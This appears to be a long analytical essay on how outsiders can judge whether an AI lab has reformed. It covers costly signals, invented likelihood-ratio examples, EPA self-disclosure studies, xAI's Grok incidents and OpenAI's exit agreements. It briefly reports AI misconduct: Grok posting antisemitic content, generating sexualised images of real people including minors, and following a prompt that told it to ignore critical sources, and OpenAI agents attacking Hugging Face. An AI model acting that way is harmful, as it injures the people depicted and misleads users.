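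One case study by Imbrie and colleagues compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model, but the researchers judged that this did little to signal a broader commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The researchers counted the lost revenue as an instalment cost and thought that it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. The comparison favours Anthropic even though Toner, one of the researchers, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

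Anthropic's delay was some evidence of its priorities at the time, assuming that the company did give up revenue for safety. The delay did not restrict what Anthropic could do next, and in 2026 the company dropped its general duty to pause. Patell and Guest describe two problems that help explain why early signals lose value. In a power shift, breaking its word becomes far more rewarding for the signaller. In a type shift, the signaller's intentions change, perhaps because new people take charge. Both can happen at a lab as its models become more valuable and its founders leave.

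### Signals and constraints

A signal reveals what a lab intends, whereas a constraint limits what it can do regardless of its intentions. Martin (2010) observed in *International Institutions* that scholars of international relations had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon's work. Outsiders can easily make the same mistake about a lab's reforms. To tell a signal from a constraint, an outsider can assume that the lab has not reformed and ask whether the act would still help. Giving up a bonus may suggest that a chief executive is remorseful, but it won't stop an unreformed one from releasing an unsafe model. A rule that no model can be released without the signature of an evaluator whom the lab cannot dismiss might prevent that release.

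A lab that volunteers for a binding rule restricts itself and also gives some evidence that it does not expect to need the freedom it is giving up. If a court imposes the rule, reformed and unreformed labs alike have to comply, so compliance does little to distinguish them. The rule still protects the public, even if people give a company less credit for controls it did not choose, as they did in Nakayachi and Watabe's experiments.

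Labs do many voluntary things partly under pressure. If a regulator is about to order an audit, an unreformed lab loses little by offering one first. An outsider should therefore ask what would have happened if the lab had not volunteered. How a lab complies with an order can also be informative, for example if it hands over relevant records that the order did not require.

The strongest constraint is an action that makes the feared conduct very difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Such a guarantee is hard to verify. A rival state would need to know that every AI system it had heard of was safe, and that there were no others. Deleting a dangerous model's weights poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because outsiders have to know that the lab kept no copy.

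### Working out the likelihood ratio

We can express these arguments numerically with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a reformed lab would take a given action divided by the probability that an unreformed lab would take it. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI labs, so all the figures below are invented.

If an outsider puts the chance that a lab has reformed at 30%, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The outsider multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, then divides the result by one plus itself to get a probability. If 90% of reformed labs and 80% of unreformed ones would apologise, an apology has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the odds to 0.48 and the probability to about 33%. If 60% of reformed labs and 15% of unreformed ones would accept a thorough audit, accepting one has a ratio of 60/15, or 4, which raises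 the probability from 30% to about 63%.

| What the lab does | Reformed labs | Unreformed labs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of reform, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Does not apologise | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 18% |
| Accepts the audit | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 63% |
| Refuses the audit | 40% | 85% | 0.5 | 17% |

Most labs would apologise whether or not they had reformed, so an apology barely changes the outsider's view, but its absence is a bad sign. Accepting the audit is enough for the business customer in the earlier example, but not for the job candidate, who needed 75% confidence, or the regulator, who needed 95% to end supervision.

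The result depends heavily on how many unreformed labs would accept an audit. If lenient auditors became easy to find and that share rose from 15% to 45%, a lab's acceptance would raise the probability that it had reformed only to 36%. An outsider with limited time should therefore concentrate on how an unreformed lab could have made the same offer. The terms of the audit usually give some clues, such as who chose the auditor and which records the auditor could see.

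### Time without a breach

Good behaviour over time is also evidence of reform. Suppose an unreformed lab commits an average of one breach a year and a reformed lab commits one every four years. If breaches occur at random at these steady rates, an unreformed lab has a 37% chance of a clean year and a reformed lab has a 78% chance, so the likelihood ratio for one clean year is about 2.1. For three clean years the ratio is about 9.5, because an unreformed lab would manage that only 5% of the time.

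These figures assume that outsiders learn of every breach. If they learn of only half, the visible rates fall to 0.5 and 0.125, and a clean record is much weaker evidence of reform.

| Apparent clean record | Likelihood ratio if outsiders see every breach | Chance of reform, from 30% | Likelihood ratio if they see half | Chance of reform, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.1 | 48% | 1.5 | 38% |
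| Three years | 9.5 | 80% | 3.1 | 57% |

Starting from 30% confidence that the lab has reformed, the regulator would need about five clean years to reach 95% if every breach came to light, and about ten if only half did. Serious breaches are probably rarer than one a year, which would make the wait longer. If an unreformed lab committed one every five years and a reformed lab one every twenty, three clean years would be only about 1.6 times as likely from the reformed lab as from the unreformed one.

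Secrecy does more damage when some labs hide more than others. Suppose a reformed lab averages 0.25 breaches a year and reports them all, while an unreformed lab averages one a year and hides three-quarters of them. Outsiders see the same average from both, so a year with no reported breaches doesn't help them tell which lab has reformed. Anyone who judged the labs by counting reported breaches would penalise the reformed lab for its honesty.

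At the same rates, a compelled constraint can protect the public better than a voluntary signal of reform. With a 30% chance that the lab has reformed, an outsider should expect about 0.78 breaches in the coming year. If a court appoints a monitor who prevents half of all breaches, whether or not the lab has reformed, the expected number falls to 0.39, although the outsider has learned nothing about the lab's intentions. If the lab had instead volunteered for the audit, and the audit itself prevented no breaches, the outsider's estimate of the chance of reform would rise to 63%, but the expected number would fall only to 0.53.

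A monitor also makes a clean record harder to interpret. If the monitor prevents half of all breaches, a clean year has the same ratio of 1.5 as when half stay hidden, so it is weaker evidence of how the lab will behave once the monitor leaves. After a change of leadership, the clean record may reflect the conduct of people who no longer run the lab.

### Acts that arrive together

After a breach, a lab may announce an audit, a safety committee and a staff hotline on the same day. Suppose that each, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4 as evidence of reform. Multiplying the three ratios gives 64, which would raise the probability of reform from 30% to 96%, enough to satisfy even the regulator.

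Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among reformed labs and among unreformed ones, doing one of these things makes the others no more likely. Often a single decision produces all three, for example when lawyers propose a standard package and the board accepts it whole. If every lab that accepts the audit also takes the committee and the hotline, the package has a ratio of 4, and the chance of reform is still 63%. Most cases probably fall between these extremes. The outsider should ask how much more likely reformed labs are than unreformed ones to add the committee, among labs that have already agreed to the audit. Acts taken months apart by different decision-makers under different pressures deserve more separate credit.

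One act can also undercut another, as CSET notes of signals in general. If a lab invites an auditor but threatens to sue a former employee for talking to a journalist, outsiders have reason to doubt how open the audit will be.

### Five tests for any act

The first test is who can undo the act. In Schelling's house sale, the seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, which would end the buyer's commitment. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that negotiating with them all would be too expensive. A lab's policy is easier to undo if its chief executive and board can rewrite it. After Anthropic's 2026 revision, thezvi wrote that there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". That may be too strong, since the same post credits the earlier, softly binding commitments with good effects on safety. Still, an outsider should give more weight to a rule that the lab cannot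 change without someone else's consent.

A promise also needs an enforcer with the power to act on a breach and a reason to use that power. A regulator may have both. A customer with a contract has the power, but may not use it if the lab's model is cheap and nobody else offers one as good. An investor who profits from the breach has little reason to enforce the promise.

The third test is how soon the act binds the lab. A lab gives up little today by making a promise about a distant danger, and it may revise the promise before it applies, as Anthropic did with its duty to pause. Schelling recommended dividing large promises into small steps. If two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross provided the other does, either may be tempted to cheat, but if they split the money into a series of small gifts, neither ever risks much. After a breach, an outsider can likewise ask the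 lab for something due within 30 days and learn from whether the lab delivers it.

The strength of a promise as evidence also depends on what the lab would lose by breaking it, compared with what it would gain at that moment. Patell and Guest warn that sums that look large now could seem trivial in an economy transformed by AI. They discuss escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the owner forfeits for breaking a commitment. A lab could do this too, with a deposit that grows with its revenue. Loss of reputation would harm the lab only if customers, staff or investors would leave.

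The last test is whether outsiders would know if the lab broke its promise. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which gave aid to post-war Europe, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. As Schelling pointed out, nobody could check whether it kept this promise, because it had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive. Outsiders can't check a lab's promise to "invest adequately in safety" either, but they can check a promise to publish named test results within 30 days of a release. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the lab, may notice breaches that customers can't, but this helps customers only if the assessor is free to report them. A promise that fails this test will usually fail the tests of enforcement and cost too, because people can't penalise a breach they don't know about.

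## Admitting responsibility

A lab that apologises may be expressing regret, accepting blame, explaining who decided what, disclosing facts that outsiders didn't know, or making an admission that a court can use. Outsiders learn little from the acts that carry little risk for the lab, because almost any lab could do them. The examples below come from an imaginary lab that released a model before finishing a promised safety test.

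| Kind of admission | Example | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | "We are sorry that this happened." | Almost none, since the lab concedes no fault |
| Acceptance of blame | "We broke our own rule." | Some reputation, and the chance to blame someone else later |
| Specific account | "Our head of product approved the release on 3 March, knowing that the test was unfinished." | Embarrassment for senior people, and the risk that records or witnesses contradict it |
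| Voluntary disclosure | "We released an earlier model in the same way, and nobody outside noticed." | Penalties and criticism that the lab might have escaped |
| Legal admission | A signed statement of these facts in a court settlement | Possible fines and damages, and a weaker defence in related cases |

Many apologies combine several elements. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed regret and accepted some blame for exit agreements that silenced former staff.

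A specific account of what went wrong is useful because outsiders can check it and compare it with the reforms that follow. If a lab admits that its head of product knowingly overrode a test, for example, outsiders can see that training junior engineers won't prevent a repeat. A statement that "our process fell short" is too vague to check, and almost any reform would seem to fit it.

The value of a voluntary disclosure depends on who already knew the facts. A lab gives up very little by publishing them the day before a newspaper does. Outsiders can ask who already knew each fact that OpenAI disclosed after its agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

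### Companies that report their own violations

The best evidence on whether disclosure predicts conduct comes from American pollution law. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for facilities that find their own violations, report them promptly, correct them and take steps to prevent repeats. Facilities must also commit to auditing themselves regularly. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under this policy between 1997 and 2003.

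The working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined what happened at facilities after they confessed. It matched each one with facilities that had not confessed but were in the same industry and had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Of the 19,986 facilities in the matched sample, 688 had confessed. Counts of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, were also available for 5,582 facilities in the sample.

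| Facilities that confessed | Change in abnormal releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Recent violations | 7% fewer, which could be chance | No detectable change |

These changes are relative to similar facilities that did not confess. The 20% fall was about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an earlier sample average of 1.7. Toffel and Short concluded that self-regulation can't "make a bad apple good". That is a little too firm, because the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant and facilities with bad records may have improved slightly. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reports that firms that confessed improved both their legal compliance and environmental performance.

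The working paper explains why a confession might be hard to fake. Auditing costs money, and a facility that reports one violation invites regulators to look for others, which is a bigger risk for a facility with more to hide. EPA staff differed in how they read confessions. One inspector told the researchers that a confession would make her less suspicious, while another thought a facility with one mistake probably had more.

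Facilities chose whether to confess, so those that did may have been better to begin with. Matching removes differences in their recent records, and comparing each facility with its own past removes differences that stay constant, such as location. But neither method removes the effect of a change that coincided with the confession. A new plant manager might report old violations and replace leaking tanks in the same month, and the new tanks would have prevented spills even if the manager had reported nothing.

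This problem matters most to a regulator who wants to force every lab to confess, because that policy works only if confessing causes improvement. An outsider who only wants to predict a lab's conduct can still learn from a confession that reflects better management, as long as better-managed companies are more likely than others to confess.

Penalties can weaken the link between confession and reform. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model confession as accepting a sure penalty to avoid the risk of a larger one. Suppose a company thinks it has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $1 million. On average, it saves money by confessing if the penalty for doing so is below $300,000, whether or not it has reformed. If investigators arrive and the chance of being caught rises to 90%, it saves money by confessing at any penalty below $900,000. A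 confession then is therefore much weaker evidence of reform. Toffel and Short cite earlier findings that facilities were more likely to confess after greater scrutiny, although another analysis of the EPA policy found no such link with inspections or enforcement.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared self-reported violations with those regulators had detected and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor. Stafford (2007), in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, says their figures show that over 90% of the self-reported violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. Anthropic's 2024 list of late and incomplete evaluations was a similar disclosure. It deserves some credit, but it doesn't show whether the company would volunteer something that could lose it a product.

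Some of the fall in toxic releases could be releases that nobody reported, because the counts came from the facilities' own reports and inspectors visited many of the confessing facilities less often. Among 178 facilities in the chemical industry, toxic emissions followed similar trends whether or not a facility had used the policy, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions. That comparison covered emissions in general, and better housekeeping may reduce those less easily than it reduces accidents. Oversight seems to help companies keep the promises they make when they confess. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short reports that monitoring such firms works better than warning them.

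### Companies that blame themselves for bad results

Lee, Peterson and Tiedens (2004) compared the explanations companies gave in their annual reports with their later share prices. Companies that took responsibility for poor performance had higher share prices a year later, according to Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. Lee's explanation was that shareholders think better of such companies because managers who accept blame seem to be in control.

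If that explanation is right, the finding is mainly about investors' trust. But share prices also respond to profits, so the companies may have performed better too. *The Blame Game* (2014) gives a reason to expect this, citing research suggesting that biased explanations of success and failure lead managers to persist with failing plans and make poorer decisions. On this view, executives who blame outside events for bad results are less likely to fix their own mistakes.

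Selection is also a problem here. A retailer that opened too many shops can admit it and close some, while a manufacturer whose product has become obsolete may have no mistake to admit and no easy way to recover. The retailer's shares could do better simply because its problem was easier to solve. Self-blame does at least appear to be uncommon. CFO, a business magazine, called it rare in executives' annual letters and quoted Tiedens's view that self-criticism is difficult but essential for executives.

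The explanations were for poor business performance, not broken promises. A chief executive who admits misjudging the market is admitting a lapse of competence, which people forgive more readily than dishonesty. The finding therefore gives little guidance on judging a lab whose leaders knowingly broke a safety rule.

### Guilt, shame and blaming others

Research on released prisoners measures later conduct directly, although it concerns people, not firms. In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) assessed 476 inmates soon after they entered jail, measuring how prone each was to guilt, to shame and to blaming others. Guilt here means feeling bad about something one has done, and shame means feeling bad about the kind of person one is. The researchers interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446.

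Inmates who were more prone to guilt reoffended less in their first year after release. Proneness to shame made no clear difference overall, because it seems to have had two opposite effects. Inmates prone to shame were more likely to blame others, and those who blamed others reoffended more. Apart from this tendency to blame others, proneness to shame appears to have been linked to less reoffending.

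The researchers measured lasting tendencies, not apologies, so their results don't show how to interpret a particular expression of remorse. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* also questions the scale they used, which treats guilt as useful and shame as harmful. It points out that Tangney and Stuewig themselves thought some shame was better than no self-critical feeling at all, at least among offenders.

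A company doesn't feel guilt, and the people who make its statements may leave before its next breach. The finding about blame is the most likely to apply to companies, because managers, like released prisoners, have little reason to change if they think someone else was at fault. This is only an analogy, but it gives outsiders a reason to look closely at whom a lab blames.

### The Grok incidents

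Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It answers users publicly on the social network X, so its failures are unusually visible. Several of the incidents involved its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before users type anything.

| When | What happened | Who or what xAI blamed | What xAI did or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
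| February 2025 | The prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | A former OpenAI employee | Reversed the change |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions | An employee who got around the review process | Reversed the change; promised to publish its prompts, tighten reviews and monitor Grok around the clock |
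| July 2025 | Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler | A code update | Apologised, removed the code and changed the prompt |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, at users' request | Users who asked for illegal images | Restricted image editing in stages, leaving gaps |

xAI's explanations in February and May were very similar. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that in both cases the company attributed the problem to a change by an individual. In the May statement, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, xAI wrote that its existing review process "was circumvented in this incident".

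xAI accepted little blame and gave an incomplete account of what happened. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company did not disclose who the employee was or how they had changed the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders needed to know how one person could get around the review, and why this was still possible three months after the February incident. They didn't need the employee's name, and publishing it might have been unfair.

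Whether the May 2025 incident at xAI was a governance breach depends partly on whether the control was sound and what leaders knew about it. If an employee got around a sound control, it was closer to a security incident. If leaders had learned in February that the control was weak and didn't fix it, they failed in their own duty. By blaming the employee, xAI in effect chose the more favourable classification, and it released too little information for anyone else to check it.

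xAI did publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This was useful, because in July outsiders could read an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The monitoring team and the stricter reviews were much harder to verify. If both were in place by July, they did not prevent Grok's antisemitic posts, which xAI said had continued for about 16 hours.

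Whether the later incidents count as recurrence depends on how broadly an outsider defines the original problem. If it is defined most narrowly, as an unauthorised change by one employee, it recurred once, in May. No similar case has come to light since, so the stricter reviews may have worked. The July posts appeared days after Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, and they followed changes the company itself made. They count as a recurrence only if the problem is defined as xAI changing Grok's behaviour without adequate checks. This broader definition is better for most outsiders, because a manager's approval doesn't make a harmful change any safer for the public.

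The sexualised images were a different kind of problem because they came from a feature that xAI chose to offer and keep. One analysis estimated that users produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour on 5 and 6 January 2026. On 9 January, xAI stopped Grok from posting images in reply to users who didn't pay, but anyone could still make them through other parts of X or the separate Grok app. On 14 January, it announced that X users could no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Verified users still could, and people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June. xAI had announced a fix without fully carrying it out, which is worse evidence about the company than the original failure.

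Some other incidents were service failures and should not count as repeats, because counting them would make any company with frequent technical trouble look dishonest. In August 2026 a technical glitch caused a burst of meaningless replies from Grok, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), while xAI said its services were still running. Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company apologised in September for an outage that also affected businesses using its computers.

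A privacy failure in July 2026 is harder to judge. A researcher found that Grok Build, the company's coding tool, was uploading users' entire code repositories, even when they had opted out of letting the company use their data to improve its model. The company changed a server setting the same day, and Musk promised to delete the data. Outsiders could test whether the uploads had stopped, but not whether the company had kept copies.

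One company's history can't establish that blaming an employee predicts recurrence. Other labs may have correctly blamed one person and had no further trouble, and such cases attract less attention. Blaming an employee is still risky because dismissing or retraining that person leaves the weak control in place. In May, xAI blamed an employee but also promised new controls, which was better than blame alone. Its February explanation is the stronger warning because the same kind of incident followed within three months.

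Two lawsuits suggest that the causes may have been higher up. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, alleges that the company fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). He says he complained repeatedly that xAI did not make safety a priority, and worried that Grok could inflame discrimination (Sizov, 2026, *xAI Fired an Engineer Who Raised the Alarm About Grok's Safety*, a Ukrainian news report). New Mexico has sued Elon Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that staff warnings went unheeded (MadRobot, 1 December 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*).

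These are allegations, and both the engineer and the state have an interest in winning. But if they are true, some employees were trying to prevent the kind of failure that xAI had blamed on their colleagues. Internal records of the warnings would be far better evidence than anything xAI has published about who was responsible.

### When lawyers advise silence

A lab might say that its lawyers won't let it admit more, and this is a serious objection. In American courts an opponent can generally use a company's own statements against it, so accepting blame in a blog post may later help someone win damages. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that companies even avoid auditing themselves for fear that the findings will be used against them. Many American states stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice case, but fewer protect an admission of fault. A careful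 lawyer may therefore let a lab express regret but cut everything else from its statement.

Silence reveals little about whether a lab has reformed, because reformed and unreformed labs get the same advice not to admit fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of reformed labs and 90% of unreformed ones refuse to admit fault. An outsider who is initially 30% confident that a lab has reformed should lower that to 25% if the lab stays silent and raise it to about 56% if the lab admits fault. Because the advice makes admissions rare, an admission can be strong evidence of reform, as long as reformed labs remain more willing to make one.

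A lab that avoids admitting fault for legal reasons can still do much to remedy a breach. It can describe what happened, in order and with dates, without conceding liability. It can also give unpublished evidence to a regulator, stop the conduct at once, and commit to a deadline for each repair. Outsiders should be more concerned about a lab that does none of these things than about one that refuses to say "we were at fault".

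Legal caution doesn't require a lab to blame someone else. During the image scandal, xAI answered journalists with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies", which it had no legal need to send. Blaming a rogue employee may be good legal strategy, since American employers are usually liable for what staff do as part of their jobs and may escape liability for what they do outside them. But an unreformed lab would have the same reason to blame an employee, so outsiders should ask for the access logs and review records before they accept that explanation.

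## Releasing staff from agreements that silence them

Former employees often know who was aware of a problem and what managers did about it, but they can tell outsiders only if their contracts leave them free to speak. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, usually even when the criticism is true. Some labs have put such clauses in the agreements people sign when they leave. If a lab later regrets this, some of the remedies it could choose would leave former employees almost as exposed as before.

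### How a release works

Under a non-disparagement clause, a former employee owes the company a duty not to criticize it. The company can end that duty with a release, a written statement that the person no longer owes it. Under California's Civil Code, a written release is valid even if the former employee gives nothing in return. The company then has no claim under the clause, and it can restore the ban only if the person agrees to sign a new agreement.

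A promise not to enforce the clause still leaves staff bound by it. Courts do not always enforce such a promise if the company got nothing in return, but they may if a former employee relied on it, for example by publishing a critical article. The company may still be able to withdraw the promise from people who have not yet spoken. Anyone who fears a lawsuit from a rich company may reasonably decide that the promise is not enough protection.

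| What the lab does | Effect on people who have already signed | Can the lab reverse it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a written release | They may criticise the company | No |
| Promises not to enforce the clause | They can probably criticise the company safely, within the limits of the promise | Often, for people who have not yet relied on it |
| Deletes the clause from future contracts | None | Yes, for people who leave later |
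| Lets people reveal that they signed | They can explain their silence but not break it | Only for people who have not yet revealed it |

Letting staff reveal an agreement is still useful. If outsiders learn that most of a lab's former safety staff have signed one, they know not to treat the lack of complaints as good news.

### Why outsiders should care

Releasing staff from these agreements gives outsiders a source of information that the lab does not control. Suppose that 100 former employees know about a breach, and that each has a 2% chance of speaking publicly if free to. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will speak. If an agreement cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that anyone speaks falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, and in practice one person speaking often encourages others, but the example shows how such agreements can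 keep a breach secret even when many people know about it.

When a lab releases former staff from agreements that silence them, fewer of its breaches are likely to stay hidden, so a clean record becomes better evidence of reform. The lab also gives up control over when they speak. Someone released today may speak three years later about something that hasn't happened yet, such as a misleading account of the lab's history.

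Former employees are not neutral witnesses. Some hold shares in the company, and others have joined a rival or left after a quarrel. Outsiders can allow for these biases when they weigh what a former employee says, but they have nothing to weigh if an agreement keeps that person silent.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Several senior staff left OpenAI in May 2024, and outsiders could only guess at their reasons because former employees were not talking. On 17 May, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported why they were silent. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's report that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company "for the rest of their lives". The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the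 company they had already earned. For many people, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI also gave departing staff only seven days to sign the exit papers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign, which put his equity at risk.

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) adds that he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

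Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. A passage that the blogger Hasnain copied from the report quotes a letter telling departing employees that to keep their equity they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days", which meant giving up claims against the company. Kwon had signed the letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Business Insider reports that in April 2023 Altman signed papers for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity, and that these papers gave the company sweeping power over that equity.

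The evidence against Kwon is stronger than the evidence against Altman. Kwon's letter stated the threat plainly. The papers Altman signed gave the company a power it could use against former staff, but a busy executive might sign them without learning how others would use that power. Even if Altman knew nothing, the company's leaders had a duty to know what it was threatening to take from people. His apology presented the failure as inattention, not bad faith.

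On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. In a statement that Quartz quotes, the company also promised to remove the clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the company released a majority of past employees, and quotes an apology from Kwon for the distress the company had caused.

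OpenAI's assurance about equity was less generous than it sounds. Even if the company never took anyone's shares, the threat of doing so could keep staff silent, so the real change was withdrawing that threat.

A mutual clause bars the company and the employee from criticising each other. OpenAI may have kept these clauses because it did not want former staff to be free to attack the company while it had to stay silent about them. It could have avoided this by offering to end both obligations together. The exception may cover only a few people, but senior staff seem the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause, and they may know the most about how leaders made decisions.

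It is also unclear whether every letter amounted to a release. OpenAI's public statement used the word "release", but BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees* describes a memo in which the company said it would not enforce the agreement. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI sue someone after publicly announcing the release. Still, a former employee with millions of dollars at stake would be safer with a signed statement that names the clause and ends it.

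The release also left OpenAI with some financial power over its critics. Its shares had no public market, so former staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale. A former employee who criticised OpenAI could therefore keep their equity but be unable to sell it. In June 2024 the company said it would treat current and former employees alike in these sales, but that promise was easier to reverse than a release.

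OpenAI acted within a week of the first report, when journalists already had the documents and current staff were angry. Almost any company in that position would have dropped the threat, so the release is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders had reformed. It was much stronger as a constraint on the company, because it gave many people a freedom to speak that OpenAI could not easily take back.

### Anthropic's statement

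Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024, Oliver Habryka alleged on LessWrong that the company had hidden such agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to reveal it, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

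Anthropic's conduct was less serious than OpenAI's, because withholding severance is a much milder threat than taking away millions of dollars someone has already earned. But its remedy was weaker in form, because McCandlish offered only a promise not to enforce the agreements, and that promise covered only criticism about safety. A former employee who thought Anthropic had misled its investors, for example, could not be sure the promise applied.

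Three of the five tests for a costly act separate the two responses most clearly:

| Test | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can undo it? | OpenAI and the former employee, together, if the letter was a true release | Anthropic alone, at least for people who had not yet spoken |
| Who would enforce it? | The former employee, by using the release as a defence in court | The former employee, who might also have to prove that the criticism concerned safety |
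| Would outsiders know if the company broke it? | Probably, if OpenAI sued; but they do not know whom it left out | Probably, if Anthropic sued; they can also ask people whether they signed |

In both cases, outsiders could learn more through former employees. Andrew Carr, who left OpenAI in 2021, posted the company's memo in full, so outsiders could read the terms themselves. Anthropic allowed former employees to reveal their agreements, so anyone could ask a former employee about one and treat a refusal to answer as informative.

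In October 2024 Anthropic added a version of its promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. This made the promise more formal, but the company can amend the policy. It could settle the matter by sending everyone who signed an agreement a written release covering criticism of any kind.

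### Whether people began to speak

Within two weeks of OpenAI's letters, current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter calling for stronger whistleblower protections. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline may help the company correct itself, but outsiders learn nothing from it unless the company passes the reports on. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, later asked Altman for details of OpenAI's whistleblower protections, citing a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of what the company had done.

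Former OpenAI employees also made allegations that summer, including that the company had released GPT-4 early in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Outsiders need claims like this one, which names a product, a place and a broken rule. The allegations don't prove that releasing staff from the agreement caused them to speak, since Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent critics, had never signed it.

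A case from September 2026 suggests that money had become less of an obstacle to speaking out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested but still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His post attracted more than 100 million views within days and helped unite three senators behind one AI safety bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon criticised the whole industry and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, so his case is a fairly mild test of what either company would tolerate.

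Current staff also spoke up. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company did not yet have a plan. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development. These employees were offering opinions, whereas the dispute that followed at OpenAI was about information.

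### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

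OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. After they objected, it wrote on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what each person had done or link the dismissals to METR.

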